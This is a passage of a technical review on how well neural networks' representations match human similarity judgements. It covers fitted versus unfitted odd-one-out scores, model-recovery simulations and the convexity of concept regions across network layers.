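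The data limit how strongly the result counts against a fixed geometry. Participants saw a central image surrounded by eight others and selected the two most similar to it, rather than picking an odd one out. Born and colleagues turned each trial into six triplets, each made of the two selected images and one rejected image, with the central image as the context and the rejected image as the odd one out. The right answer is therefore always an image that the participant found less similar to the context than the other two. A model with fixed distances could often find it by choosing whichever of the three lies farthest from the central image. None of the three methods in the table does this, and only the full model uses the central image at all, so some of its advantage may come simply from having that information. Born and colleagues also divided the data by trial and not by image, so they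 mostly tested new combinations of familiar photographs, which is easier than testing unseen objects, as the 2022 survey did.

Context may also matter less when nothing draws attention to a particular feature, as on THINGS, where fixed vectors already come close to the ceiling. A more direct test would be to ask people about the same three images under different instructions. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) has such data, from people who chose the odd one out of three generated images either overall or with respect to a named visual aspect. If the answer changes with the aspect, a single table of distances can't reproduce all the choices.

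## Whether a fitted model is the more human-like one

VGG19, a convolutional network trained to label ImageNet photographs, matches 46.8 per cent of the human choices on THINGS before any fitting. DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, matches 41.3 per cent. Once researchers fit a linear transform to each, DINOv2 is slightly ahead, at 56.5 per cent against 55.7. The fitted scores are enough for predicting human answers, but psychologists and neuroscientists often compare networks to learn which one represents objects more as people do. For that purpose, it is unclear which comparison to trust, because the fit may remove a superficial mismatch or may supply the human structure itself.

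These scores come from *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, in which Itamar Avitan and Tal Golan tested whether fitted scores can identify the right model. Nobody knows which model is right when the answers come from humans, so they replaced the participants with neural networks.

### Networks as participants

Model recovery checks an analysis by generating artificial data from one candidate model and testing whether the analysis identifies that model among all the candidates. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) applied this to brain research by substituting known networks for brain recordings. They found that success varied a good deal and depended on the images they used. But their artificial recordings contained no noise, whereas real participants are inconsistent.

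Avitan and Golan took 20 networks: classifiers, networks trained without labels and networks trained on image-text pairs. For each one they fitted a square matrix W to 4.5 million THINGS answers, much as in the naive transform but with the penalty that pulls W towards a multiple of the identity. They then set the temperature of each network's softmax so that, over 1,000 triplets that about 30 people had judged,

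average of max(p₁, p₂, p₃) = 0.678

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the network's probabilities for the three possible answers and 0.678 is the noise ceiling on these triplets. After this calibration every network was as inconsistent as people are, however well or badly it predicted them.

In each simulated experiment, one fitted network served as the generator. It answered each new random triplet once, by a random draw from its probabilities. If the probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first object had a 70 per cent chance of being the odd one out. All 20 networks then went back to their original vectors, and each got a new W fitted to the artificial answers, so the generator also started without the matrix that had produced the data. As in the 2022 survey, the test triplets used a third of the images, held out of the fit. Here each third was the test set in turn, and each network's result was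 the average of its three scores. Recovery succeeded if the generator had the highest average of the 20.

Combining 20 generators with 30 random seeds gave 600 simulated experiments at each of 18 data sizes, from 50 to 4.2 million training triplets. Guessing would identify the generator 5 per cent of the time.

### How often the right model came first

With a few thousand triplets, the best-fitting network was the right one in less than 20 per cent of the experiments. With 100,000 triplets the figure was still below 50 per cent, and with 4.2 million, about as many as THINGS contains, it was still below 80 per cent, even though the right network was always among the candidates.

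Differences in the number of adjustable entries in W do not explain this. VGG19 has 4,096 features, so its W has almost 17 million entries, while a network with 512 features has about 262,000. But when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to its 500 main directions, making all the matrices the same size, recovery did not improve.

Adding ten more networks, most of them trained on image-text pairs, lowered recovery to about 70 per cent. Researchers often want to know only which kind of network is closer to people, but that was also hard to determine. The best-fitting network shared the generator's type of training objective, out of three types, in 73.7 per cent of cases, and its architecture type, convolutional or transformer, in 70.3 per cent. This result does not directly undermine the 2022 survey's conclusions about objectives, which rest largely on unfitted scores, but it does count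 against drawing the same conclusions from fitted scores.

The errors favoured some networks over others. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP repeatedly ranked first on answers that other networks had generated. Removing CLIP would not solve the problem, because four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data.

The same CLIP network also has the highest fitted score on the real human answers, 59.6 per cent. Its false victories on the artificial data seem a reason to distrust that lead, but some of them may reflect a real similarity to people. Every generator had first been fitted to human answers, so a network that starts out close to the human geometry has an advantage on all the artificial data.

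### Four levels of flexibility

A natural response is to give the fit less freedom. Avitan and Golan compared four levels of freedom. With no fitting, the original vectors are used unchanged. With one weight per dimension, the fit can stretch or shrink the existing axes but not mix them. A narrow matrix can mix them but keeps only a few directions (30 in the table below), while a full matrix has no such limit. The table gives accuracy on the real THINGS answers, for images not used in fitting.

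| Fit | Adjustable numbers for 1,024 features | Average of 20 networks | Worst to best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9–53.7% |
| One weight per dimension | 1,024 | 49.4% | 39.9–55.8% |
| Narrow matrix | 30,720 | 55.7% | 51.2–59.4% |
| Full matrix | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 50.7–59.6% |

As the fit was given more freedom, predictive accuracy rose but recovery fell, meaning that the network that generated the data ranked first less often. This is the trade-off between predictive accuracy and identifiability. Part of the reason may be that the gap between the worst and best networks, shown in the last column, shrinks from about 17 points to 9.

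The paper's main text reports a gain in accuracy at every step, including the last, from the narrow matrix to the full one. In the scores above, however, the narrow matrix did better for 16 of the 20 networks, even though the full matrix has 34 times as many adjustable numbers. A researcher who uses a full matrix by default may therefore lose identifiability without gaining accuracy.

High recovery without fitting confirms that the 20 geometries differ, but it doesn't establish that unfitted scores will find the most human-like network when the data come from people, whose own representations are not among the candidates. In those simulations, the generator's answers came from its unfitted vectors, and the candidates were unfitted too. The generator's own predictions were therefore the best possible by construction, and another network could score higher only through luck in the random draws.

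### Why the wrong model can fit better

Fitting a model to human similarity judgements can remove the difference between a network that was already close to those judgements and one that was not. Suppose one network spreads its images mostly by colour and only slightly by whether they show an animal, another does the reverse, and people judge similarity mainly by whether there is an animal. A matrix fitted to people's answers will shrink the colour direction and stretch the animal direction in the first network but hardly change the second, so the two networks will then predict much the same answers.

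For each of the 20 networks, Avitan and Golan computed the squared distances between all 1,854 images before and after the fit to human answers, then correlated the resulting tables. Before fitting, the correlations between different networks were typically between 0.2 and 0.5. After fitting, they were all high, and every network had moved closer to VICE, a statistical model built from the human answers alone. Some convergence was inevitable because all the fits had the same target. Convergence is desirable if the goal is a human-like similarity space, but it makes the networks harder to tell apart.

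Networks that shifted more during fitting tended to be worse at reproducing other networks' answers and at relearning their own. The shift is measured as 1 minus the correlation between a network's own distances before and after fitting. It was lowest for the CLIP ResNet-50, at 0.17, and was 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-V2, a classifier that the simulations often failed to recover. A regression related the generator's lead over each rival in test accuracy to the properties of both networks. The lead was larger when the rival had shifted more (standardised coefficient 0.495) and smaller when the generator had shifted more (−0.228 in the paper's table, −0.251 in its text).

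The small number of images may partly explain both the plateau in recovery and the role of the shift. Each fit used millions of training triplets, but they all came from about 990 images. More triplets determine the distances among those images more precisely, but provide little information about directions in which only the test images differ. A network whose original geometry is already roughly right depends less on W to get the test images right. This explanation remains a conjecture because the simulations did not vary the share of images used for training.

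The generator's effective dimensionality after fitting was the other significant factor. Its lead was smaller when its fitted representations were spread over more directions (−0.455), but its effective dimensionality before fitting had no detectable effect. Fitting lowered effective dimensionality for 19 of the 20 networks, for example from 47 to 16 for the CLIP ResNet-50 and from 476 to 74 for DINOv2. It rose from 138 to 218 for EfficientNet-B7, which was also often misidentified. Presumably, 200 directions are harder to recover than 16 from answers that differ from the generator's first choice about a third of the time.

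The evidence on dimensionality is weaker than the evidence on the shift. The regression's 11,400 comparisons come from only 20 networks, and the 95 per cent interval for the coefficient runs from −0.84 to −0.18. When Avitan and Golan used intrinsic dimension instead, it had no significant effect, while both shifts still did.

### The case for fitting

A higher score after fitting does not show that the original network was more human-like, but fitting can still be useful in practice. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured gains in few-shot learning and anomaly detection from the gLocal transform, and those gains do not depend on whether CLIP was the most human-like network to begin with. A fitted network that matches 59.6 per cent of human choices on new images does predict those choices, and Avitan and Golan themselves give brain-computer interfaces as a case where accurate prediction is useful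 whatever the mechanism.

There is also a scientific case for some fitting. Even a network that processed images much as people do would be unlikely to match their judgements exactly without adjustment, because learning to recognise objects does not determine how much size should count relative to colour when someone judges similarity. In Nosofsky's theory, these weights change with context, so no single unfitted set could be right in every context. People also differ from one another, so without any adjustment one person might fail as a model of another. These are good reasons to fit a weight for each dimension, but much weaker reasons to fit a million free parameters.

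Unfitted scores depend on technical choices too. NASNet-L scores 38.0 per cent here but scored 51.7 in the 2022 survey, probably because the two studies measured similarity differently or used different layers. VGG19's lead over DINOv2 could also be an artefact of such choices.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose that a model should be fitted to brain data using only the strictest set of mappings that predicts one subject's brain responses from another's as accurately as possible. They deny that prediction and identification inherently conflict. In brain scans of people looking at 1,000 pictures, a method that matches individual units did poorly at predicting one person's responses from another's. It was also worse than penalised linear regression at telling brain areas apart, because it failed to recognise the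 same area in two people as the same. Too flexible a mapping also made identification harder. In a population of simulated subjects, a seven-layer network used as the mapping blurred the differences between the subjects' layers.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, got a different ordering when they tested how well each measure separates 35 vision models by family. They scored the measures with d′, the difference between average similarity within families and between families, divided by the spread. RSA, which involves no fitting, scored 3.95, compared with 3.59 for unit matching, 3.03 for Procrustes and 2.02 for unrestricted linear regression. The orderings differ partly because the teams disagree on what counts as the same. Thobani and colleagues use one brain area in two subjects, which should match, while Wu and colleagues use two models of one family and concede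 that models from different families may sometimes converge.

The simulations on THINGS fit the second result better, but they concern single choices among three images, and Avitan and Golan say that we cannot infer from them how severe the trade-off is for brain data. Applying Thobani and colleagues' proposal to similarity judgements would mean learning which transforms turn one person's similarity space into another's. THINGS is poorly suited to that because it has only about 380 answers per person.

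Fitting in both directions may be easier to adopt than the rest of the proposal. When a network's features are used to predict human data, the fit can give little weight to any feature that people lack. Predicting the network's features from the human data reveals those extra features. In the brain scans, regression from model to brain barely distinguished networks with a brain-like spatial layout from those without one, while regression from brain to model distinguished them clearly.

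### Better measures and better images

Work from 2026 has mostly looked beyond a single score or changed the test images. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) identify which patterns of brain response recur when the same person sees the same pictures again, then check which of them appear in a model's predictions. In some cases, a trained network and one with random weights predicted responses about equally well but captured different patterns. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tests whether a model that matches one brain region also reproduces that region's pattern of similarity to other regions. Models that looked equivalent on the standard score differed sharply on this test, and even top-ranked models often failed it. A similar analysis for THINGS might show which human dimensions a network captures before and after fitting.

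New images from the same source as the training images are a weak test of whether a fitted model is more human-like. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) shows this weakness in a simulated zebrafish, where the true circuit is known. An automated search found models that were highly accurate on held-out data similar to the training data but failed on a different kind of stimulus. Building known facts about the circuit's structure into the search helped it recover the mechanism.

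Researchers can go further and choose stimuli on which the candidate models disagree. Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte reviewed this approach in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in August 2026 (Kriegeskorte Lab, *New Publication*, 2026). Kriegeskorte gives the example of handwritten digits in an interview published by the Zuckerman Institute, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*. People and models all read ordinary digits almost perfectly, so these can't distinguish between the models. Golan therefore synthesised images for every pair of models and every pair of digits, so that one model confidently read, for example, a 3 and the other a 7, and asked people what they saw. Their answers favoured models that also model how each digit can look over those that only discriminate between digits.

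The method also works for similarity judgements. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* applied it to faces, using sets of images designed to make the predictions of several networks differ. The results favoured a network trained to infer the 3D face model that produced an image. For THINGS, the simplest version would be to fit all the networks, find triplets where they predict different odd items, and ask people to judge those triplets. Kriegeskorte adds that two models that disagree may both be wrong, and that his group usually finds all its current models to be wrong. Model recovery cannot detect when every model is wrong, because the true model is always among its candidates.

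## Convex concept regions across the layers of a network

Odd-one-out scores depend on the distances between individual objects, but people also sort objects into concepts. A concept such as "cat" covers many different animals, so it takes up a region of a similarity space rather than a single point. In 1990, Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, proposed that natural concepts occupy convex regions, where every point between any two members is also a member. For example, a disc is convex, but a crescent and a ring are not.

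### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, like Shepard's psychological space, represent similarity as closeness. Their axes are quality dimensions, and *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) gives temperature, weight, brightness and pitch as examples. Some dimensions come with the senses, and people learn others. Young children, for instance, confuse a liquid's volume with its height in the container until they learn to separate the two at about five. Dimensions that people can't perceive separately, such as the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour, form a domain.

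If the concept of red is convex, every shade between two shades of red is also red. Convexity is meant as a criterion for natural concepts, which many languages have words for and children learn without much instruction. It excludes artificial ones, such as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue after it.

We might expect concepts to be convex because convex concepts are easy to learn. If two examples belong to a convex concept, so does everything between them, so a learner can generalise by interpolation. *Spaces in the Brain* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 2016) describes a similar advantage in learning to reach for things. Under ideal conditions, someone who has learned to reach three points on a plane can work out the movement to any other point on it. The overlap of two convex regions is also convex, so a learner who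 knows "red" and "round" gets a convex region for "red and round" without new examples, although "red or round" need not be convex.

Warglien and Gärdenfors (2011), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, add an argument from communication. In a conversation, each remark changes what the other person has in mind. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two people's states of mind, and let f give their states after another exchange. The two have reached an understanding when

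f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂)

so that a further exchange would change nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists if f is continuous and maps a closed, bounded and convex set into itself. This holds even if the two people have different conceptual spaces.

The theorem is weak support for the claim that concepts are convex. It guarantees that a stable pair exists, but not that a conversation will reach it or that the two people will then mean the same thing. It also applies to the whole spaces rather than to the regions of single concepts. Warglien and Gärdenfors acknowledge that convexity is not strictly necessary. The guarantee also holds for a banana-shaped set, because one can straighten it into a convex set and bend it back.

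A game from Gerhard Jäger and Robert van Rooij has more to do with single concepts. One player, the sender, sees a colour and sends one of a fixed number of signals, and the other picks a colour in response. The more similar the two colours are, the better both players do. The sender should therefore choose the signal whose usual response is closest to the colour they saw, and in equilibrium each signal stands for a convex region of colours.

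### Prototypes, and an objection

The sender's rule is also the link between convexity and prototype theory. People find some members of a category more typical than others, so that a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin. Suppose that the mind stores one typical point, or prototype, for each concept and assigns every new object to the nearest one. This divides the space into cells, in what mathematicians call a Voronoi tessellation. An object x belongs with prototype p rather than q if

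‖x − p‖² < ‖x − q‖²

Multiplying this out, the term ‖x‖² appears on both sides and cancels:

‖p‖² − 2x · p < ‖q‖² − 2x · q

The remaining terms are linear in x, so the boundary between p and q is flat. The cell of p is the intersection of the half-spaces on p's side of each such boundary. Each half-space is convex, so the cell is too.

The argument depends on Euclidean distance, and people's judgements don't always fit it. City-block distance, the sum of the differences along each dimension, fits some of them better. Suppose two concepts have prototypes at (0, 0) and (8, 4). The point (5, 0) is a city-block distance of 5 from the first prototype and 7 from the second, and (1, 8) is 9 from the first and 11 from the second, so both points belong to the first concept. Their midpoint, (3, 4), is 7 from the first prototype and 5 from the second. It falls outside the first concept, which is therefore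 not convex.

Gärdenfors and Williams, in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, noted that city-block cells are sometimes only star-shaped. In a star-shaped region, everything between a member and the prototype is also a member, but something between two arbitrary members may not be. Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that prototype theory supports the claim that regions are star-shaped, but not the stronger claim that they are convex. If a penguin is a bird, then anything between a penguin and the typical bird should be a bird, but nothing follows about what lies between a penguin and an ostrich. He adds that star-shaped regions would also explain why some members seem more typical than others, and would take no more memory to store than convex ones.

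In *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors accepts that prototypes alone imply only star-shaped regions. He considers convexity a stronger, empirical hypothesis that gives the theory most of its content because it could turn out to be false. He also rejects a proposed counterexample, that swans are black or white but not grey. He argues that colour does not determine whether something is a swan, and that people would call a yellow bird a swan if it were like one in every other way.

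The reply makes sense of the proposal but also shows how hard the proposal is to test. If a theorist can decide after seeing black swans that colour doesn't matter, few observations will count against convexity. Gärdenfors admits that his prediction about shapes can't be tested directly until someone specifies the structure of the space of shapes. The best evidence he cites comes from perceptual domains such as colour, taste and vowels, where researchers have a good idea of what the dimensions are. A neural network avoids this difficulty in one respect, because its space is fully known.

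### Measuring convexity in a network

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) introduced two ways to measure convexity in a network. A revised version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025 under the same title.

The researchers measure decision regions. The decision region of "cat" contains every input the model labels as a cat, including any dogs it mistakes for cats. A network pretrained without labels has no such regions, so they froze it, trained a single linear layer on top to predict the classes, and used that layer's predictions. They kept the same predicted labels at every layer of the network, so only the positions of the points change between layers.

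Euclidean convexity concerns straight lines. A region S is convex in this sense if, for any x and y in S and any t between 0 and 1,

t x + (1 − t) y is also in S

To score a class at one layer, the researchers sample pairs of inputs that the network assigns to that class. They place ten evenly spaced points on the line between each pair's vectors and feed these points through the remaining layers. The pair's score is the share of the ten points that the network also assigns to the class. For example, if the network classifies eight of the points between two "cat" inputs as "cat", the pair scores 0.8. The class's score is the average over its pairs.

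Graph convexity concerns paths through the data. Real inputs may occupy a curved surface within the space, and a straight line between two of them can leave that surface and pass through points that no real image would produce. The graph method uses only real inputs:

1. Make each input's vector at the chosen layer a node, and connect it to its ten nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. The length of each connection is the distance between the two vectors.
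2. Sample pairs of nodes with the same predicted label.
3. Find the shortest path between the two nodes of each pair with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that works outwards from one node and always extends the shortest route found so far.
4. Score the path by the share of its interior nodes (those between the two ends) that have the same predicted label. A pair with a direct connection scores 1, and a pair with no path between them scores 0.
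5. Average the scores over all pairs and classes.

Suppose that there are three pairs of cats. The path between the first pair has three interior nodes, two cats and a fox. The second pair are direct neighbours, and no path joins the third. The graph convexity is then

(2/3 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.56

In a test on 5,000 images, connecting each point to its 3, 5, 10 or 20 nearest neighbours gave similar results. Connecting all points within a fixed distance worked badly because it left many pairs without a path and pulled the scores towards zero. Hubs could also cause problems. These are points that, in high-dimensional spaces, can be among the nearest neighbours of very many others, so many shortest paths would run through them. Tětková and colleagues checked for hubs and found only mild effects in most domains.

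### Why the last layer is always convex

A classifier's final step computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The score for class k is a linear function of the last layer's vector z:

a_k(z) = w_k · z

The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Suppose one image scores 3 for cat and 1 for dog, and another scores 2 for cat and 1.5 for dog. Each score is linear in the vector x, so halfway between the two images' vectors it is the average of its two values, 2.5 for cat and 1.25 for dog. Cat scores higher than dog at both ends, so it also scores higher at every point between them, and the same holds against any other class. The decision regions in the last layer are therefore convex by construction. The same algebra applies to prototypes, where the comparison was also linear in x.

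A Euclidean convexity of 100 per cent in the last layer is no evidence that the network has learned human-like concepts, because a network with random weights would get the same score. High scores just before the last layer are also weak evidence, because only a few operations separate those layers from an output that is guaranteed to be convex. High scores in earlier layers are more informative, since a deep network can in principle divide the space at those layers into regions of any shape, including disconnected ones.

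The guarantee does not cover the true labels. If the model misclassifies some dogs as cats, the true cats need not form a convex region even in the last layer. The guarantee also does not cover graph convexity, which remained below 100 per cent in the last layer, in some cases well below.

### Why the two scores can disagree

A region can be convex along straight lines and still have a low graph score. Suppose a network places house cats in one cluster and lions in another, with an empty gap between them, and labels everything in the gap "cat". Every straight line from a house cat to a lion then stays inside the cat region. But the shortest path through real images may run through nearby dogs, or there may be no path.

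If a class forms a crescent, its graph score can be perfect because neighbouring images connect one end to the other. Its straight-line score can be lower, because a line between the two ends crosses the hollow, where the network may predict something else. The straight-line score corresponds to generalising by blending examples directly, and the graph score to generalising by following the structure of the data. Tětková and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between the two scores across classes, both before and after fine-tuning.

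Transforming the space also affects the scores differently. Invertible linear maps preserve Euclidean convexity because they send straight lines to straight lines. Graph convexity is only guaranteed to survive rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, because other linear maps can change which points are neighbours. Fitting an invertible linear transform to human similarity judgements can therefore change a concept's graph convexity but not its Euclidean convexity. Any measure that stays the same under all invertible linear maps, including Euclidean convexity, places very little constraint on which things are alike.

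### Convexity in five kinds of data

Tětková and colleagues measured five networks, each pretrained without class labels. Four are transformers, and the fifth, for human movement, is convolutional. The table describes the networks in the 2023 version. The accuracy columns compare a linear layer on the frozen network with the fully fine-tuned network, and the last column gives the pretrained network's graph convexity with randomly assigned labels.

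| Domain | Network and task | Classes | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Graph convexity, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | data2vec, ImageNet categories | 1,000 | 46.8% | 83.6% | 0.13% |
| Text | RoBERTa, topics of newsgroup posts | 20 | 60% | 69% | 5.13% |
| Audio | wav2vec 2.0, spoken digits | 10 | 64% | 99.9% | 9.15% |
| Medical images | I-JEPA, types of blood cell | 8 | 85.3% | 93.5% | 12.74% |
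| Movement | Wrist-sensor network, levels of activity | 4 | 72.2% | 77.0% | 25.05% |

With C classes of equal size, a node on the path has a 1 in C chance of having the right label by accident, so the random score is close to 1/C. Raw scores from different domains are therefore not comparable. A score of 30 per cent is hardly better than chance for four classes but 300 times the chance level for 1,000. The 2025 version corrects for this, when comparing clusterings of images, with

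normalised convexity = (c − b) / (1 − b)

where c is the raw score and b is 1/C. For a raw score of 30 per cent, this gives 0.07 with four classes and 0.30 with 1,000.

All the networks scored well above their random baselines, before and after fine-tuning. These baselines are easy to beat, since they shuffle the labels but keep the points where they are. A higher score shows that inputs with the same predicted label tend to be near one another, but it doesn't show that training produced this arrangement. Pictures of the same thing often have similar colours and textures, and a network with random weights might preserve some of that similarity.

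The 2025 version reports that convexity increased across the layers of every model. The details in the 2023 version are less uniform:

- In the movement network, Euclidean convexity was already about 80 per cent at the first measured layer before fine-tuning, and it rose to the guaranteed 100. Graph convexity also rose, but stayed lower.
- In the audio network, both scores generally increased with depth, and Euclidean convexity was mostly the higher of the two.
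- In the medical network, both scores rose fastest in the early layers. Graph convexity then levelled off at 78.4 per cent.
- In the pretrained text network, graph convexity stayed roughly constant from the first layer to the last, while Euclidean convexity rose sharply in the second half.
- The image network had the lowest scores, as one would expect with 1,000 classes.

A rising Euclidean score needs careful interpretation. In the text network, the score rose sharply in the layers closest to the output, where the softmax makes high scores likely anyway, and the graph score did not rise with it. Unlike in the other networks, the two scores were also unrelated across classes before fine-tuning. Tětková and colleagues suggest that the decision regions were in several disconnected pieces.

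Fine-tuning generally increased both kinds of convexity. In the medical network, final graph convexity rose from 78.4 to 98.9 per cent, or from 0.75 to 0.99 on the normalised scale. Convexity also rose in the text network, but closely related topics remained mixed together, so some shortest paths between posts on one topic ran through posts on another.

An increase in the later layers is unsurprising, because fine-tuning trains a network to separate the classes. The Euclidean score can rise at the first layer even if only the later layers have changed, because the interpolated points pass through all the remaining layers. Fine-tuning also substantially changes which images fall in a decision region such as "cat", since the frozen image network labels fewer than half the images correctly and the fine-tuned one more than four fifths. The scores therefore show that the fine-tuned network's own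 categories are more convex, but they do not establish that a fixed set of cat images has moved into a more convex shape.

Graph convexity also overlaps with older measures of how well points are grouped. In the 2025 version, the researchers grouped 5,000 ImageNet images from 100 classes in 24 ways and scored each grouping. Normalised convexity had a correlation of 0.86 with the silhouette coefficient, which compares distances within a group with distances to the nearest other group, and 0.91 with a measure of how well the groups matched the true ImageNet classes. High graph convexity may therefore largely reflect tight, well-separated clusters. Such clusters are usually convex, but they have other properties that could matter as much.

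### Predicting what a network will learn

If convex concepts are easier to learn, a pretrained network's most convex classes should be the ones it recognises best after fine-tuning. The researchers compared each class's convexity before fine-tuning with its recall afterwards (the share of the class's members that the model labels correctly).

For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the 2025 version reports a correlation of 0.265 between recall and graph convexity averaged over all layers. With so many classes, a correlation this large is very unlikely to be chance. It is also much stronger than the correlations between recall and three estimates of each class's intrinsic dimension, none of which exceeded 0.083. For Euclidean convexity, the 2023 version reports a similar correlation with recall, 0.24, for classes from all five domains.

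The 2025 version also fitted a straight line in each domain to predict recall from last-layer graph convexity. The table gives R², the share of the variation in recall that the line accounts for.

| Data | Classes | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 0.072 |
| Text | 20 | 0.121 |
| Audio | 10 | 0.008 |
| Medical images | 8 | 0.183 |
| Movement | 4 | 0.690 |
| All domains, with 50 of the image classes | 92 | 0.268 |

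The relationship is weak wherever there are enough classes to measure it well. Convexity accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation among the image classes. The R² of 0.69 for movement comes from only four points, and a value at least that high would occur about one time in six if the variables were unrelated. There was almost no variation to predict for audio, because the fine-tuned network recognised 99.9 per cent of the digits. Logarithmic and log-linear curves fit no better than a straight line in any domain.

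The pooled correlation is higher than most of the others but harder to interpret. Domains with fewer classes have higher convexity scores to begin with, and network accuracy also differs between domains. These differences can produce a correlation in the pooled data even if convexity and accuracy are unrelated within each domain.

The relationship may look weak for images partly because the measurements are noisy. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so the measured recall for a class with a true recall of 84 per cent will typically be off by about 5 points. If so, the true relationship is somewhat stronger than the measured one, though probably still modest.

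Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, suggests in his university's article *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025) that convexity could indicate how well a model will learn a specific task. According to the article, developers might one day deliberately train models to form convex regions. The correlation supports the first idea only weakly and can't establish the second, because some classes may be easier to recognise than others. Photographs of zebras look like each other and unlike anything else, so zebras will probably form a compact region before fine-tuning and be easy to recognise after it, even if convexity contributes nothing. Researchers could test whether convexity itself helps by making some classes more convex during pretraining and checking whether the network then learns them better.

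The test also differs from the situation Gärdenfors had in mind. Tětková and colleagues present it as a test of whether convexity helps learning from few examples, but the image network was fine-tuned on all of ImageNet, with more than a thousand labelled images per class. With so many examples, a network can learn a region of almost any shape. Convexity should help most with only five or ten, so fine-tuning on small samples would be a fairer test and might show a stronger effect.

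None of these measurements uses human similarity judgements. People define the classes, but the regions depend on the network's predictions, so a network could have perfectly convex categories and still disagree with people about which objects are alike. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) therefore compared convexity directly with human odd-one-out choices in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*.

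## Convexity and human odd-one-out choices in vision transformers

A network's concepts can be convex even when its similarity judgements differ from people's. Suppose that a network represents photographs as points on a circle, so that the cosine similarity of two photographs depends only on the angle between them. Apples lie near 0 degrees, cars near 20, lemons near 180 and aeroplanes near 200, each in a tight cluster. Every concept is convex, because the shortest path between two photographs of the same kind passes only through photographs of that kind. But given an apple, a lemon and a car, the network pairs the apple with the car (a cosine similarity of 0.94) and makes the lemon the odd one out, whereas most people would choose the car. Its choice also differs from most people's for the other three combinations of three different kinds.

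The reverse can also happen. For example, apples and lemons might alternate at 0, 5, 10 and 15 degrees, and cars and aeroplanes at 180, 185, 190 and 195. Any two fruits are then closer to each other than to a vehicle, so the network's choices match people's on all four combinations. But if the graph connects each photograph only to the ones beside it, the path between the two apples runs through a lemon, and the graph convexity of "apple" is 0.

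Dorszewski and colleagues illustrate these possibilities with the same four kinds of object, then ask which of them occur in trained networks. They measured twelve networks from three families of vision transformer. ViT learned to classify labelled images, while BEiT and data2vec learned without labels, by predicting what belongs in hidden parts of an image. Each family has a base size with 12 layers and a large size with 24, each in a pretrained and a fine-tuned version.

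The researchers measured odd-one-out accuracy on the THINGS triplets. To measure graph convexity, they drew 100 random images from each of the 27 broad THINGS categories, which crowd workers had established. They scored the convexity of these human categories, whereas Tětková and colleagues had scored the regions that a network assigns to each class. Random labels would score about 1/27, or 3.7 per cent.

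The two scores depend on different parts of the geometry. Graph convexity is high if animals have mostly other animals around them, wherever the animals as a group lie. A random triplet usually contains objects from three different categories, so the odd-one-out choice depends on how the categories lie relative to one another. If all 27 categories were equally large, 89 per cent of triplets would be of this kind, but they differ in size, so the true share is lower. The scores also measure closeness differently. Odd-one-out accuracy compares the directions of vectors, while the neighbour graph uses Euclidean distances, which also depend on the vectors' lengths.

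### How the two scores change with depth

Odd-one-out accuracy generally rose through the first half of a network, peaked around the middle and fell towards the end. Convexity also rose through the first half, then kept rising in the fine-tuned networks but levelled off or fell in the pretrained ones. The table gives percentages averaged over the six networks of each kind.

| Score | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
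|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy, pretrained | 37.5 | 43.0 | 37.7 |
| Odd-one-out accuracy, fine-tuned | 37.6 | 44.6 | 38.3 |
| Graph convexity, pretrained | 14.6 | 43.4 | 42.3 |
| Graph convexity, fine-tuned | 14.9 | 48.5 | 69.2 |

The averages for the pretrained networks hide large differences between families. In BEiT large, convexity rose from 10.6 to 48.8 per cent and then fell to 20.2, while accuracy rose from 36.6 to 44.5 per cent and then fell to 37.0. In ViT large, convexity was higher in the last layer (58.7 per cent) than in the middle (41.4), but accuracy fell from 43.3 to 34.5 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Like the circle with cars next to apples, the last layer of ViT therefore keeps members of a category together but places the categories in an order that people don't share.

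ViT's low score may partly depend on how the researchers reduced each image to a single vector. They used the class token for ViT and the average of the other tokens for BEiT and data2vec, matching what each network's own classifier uses. In the 2022 survey, a vision transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored about 10 points higher than either pretrained ViT here.

Most studies compare only the last or second-to-last layer with human judgements. In these networks, that would miss the layers that best match human choices. Even so, the highest score in the tables, 47.4 per cent in the middle of fine-tuned BEiT large, is far below the ceiling of 67.22 per cent.

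Dorszewski and colleagues explain the profiles by dividing a network into two phases. The first half builds concepts, and grouping things roughly as people do helps with this. The second half processes those concepts for the training task. If the task is to fill in hidden parts of an image, the network needs detail again, so its late layers may break the concepts down into simpler features and come to resemble the early layers. If the task is classification, the network has to separate the classes but need not preserve the similarities between them, so convexity can rise while agreement with people falls.

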